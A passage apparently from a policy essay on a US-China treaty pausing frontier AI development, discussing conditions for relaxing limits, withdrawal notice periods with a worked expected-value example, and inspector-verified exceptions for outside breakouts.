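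Conditions for relaxing a limit benefit more than any other feature from early work that needs no treaty. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on which dangers matter and what would address them, though he expects contradictory answers at first. AI companies could also turn their own rules for releasing models into conditions that governments might adopt. If both countries knew roughly what would end a pause, each would have less reason to fear that the other meant to make it permanent.

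### Easy exit and firm restraint

A short notice period lets a state respond sooner if its rival abandons the limit, but it also makes leaving easier for the rival. It attracts signatories only if the added protection outweighs the added risk that rivals leave. Take the state from the opening example, which values a limit that everyone keeps at 10, no limit at 4, and a rival's breakout at −20. With a 12-month notice period, it might think its rival 85% likely to stay and comply. Signing is then worth 5.5, more than the 4 it gets with no limit, so it signs. A four-month period might reduce the damage from a breakout from −20 to −5. But if the chance that the rival stays and complies falls to 55%, signing is worth only 3.25 and the state refuses.

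One compromise would be to set different notice periods for different reasons for leaving. A government might have to give 12 months' notice in general, but only four if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building a data centre large enough to break the limit. A member could then still leave quickly in Finke's scenario, but one that only wanted to race would have to wait. The parties would have to let the inspectors confirm this by themselves, because if Washington and Beijing each had a veto, either could hold the other to the longer period while the outsider finished building.
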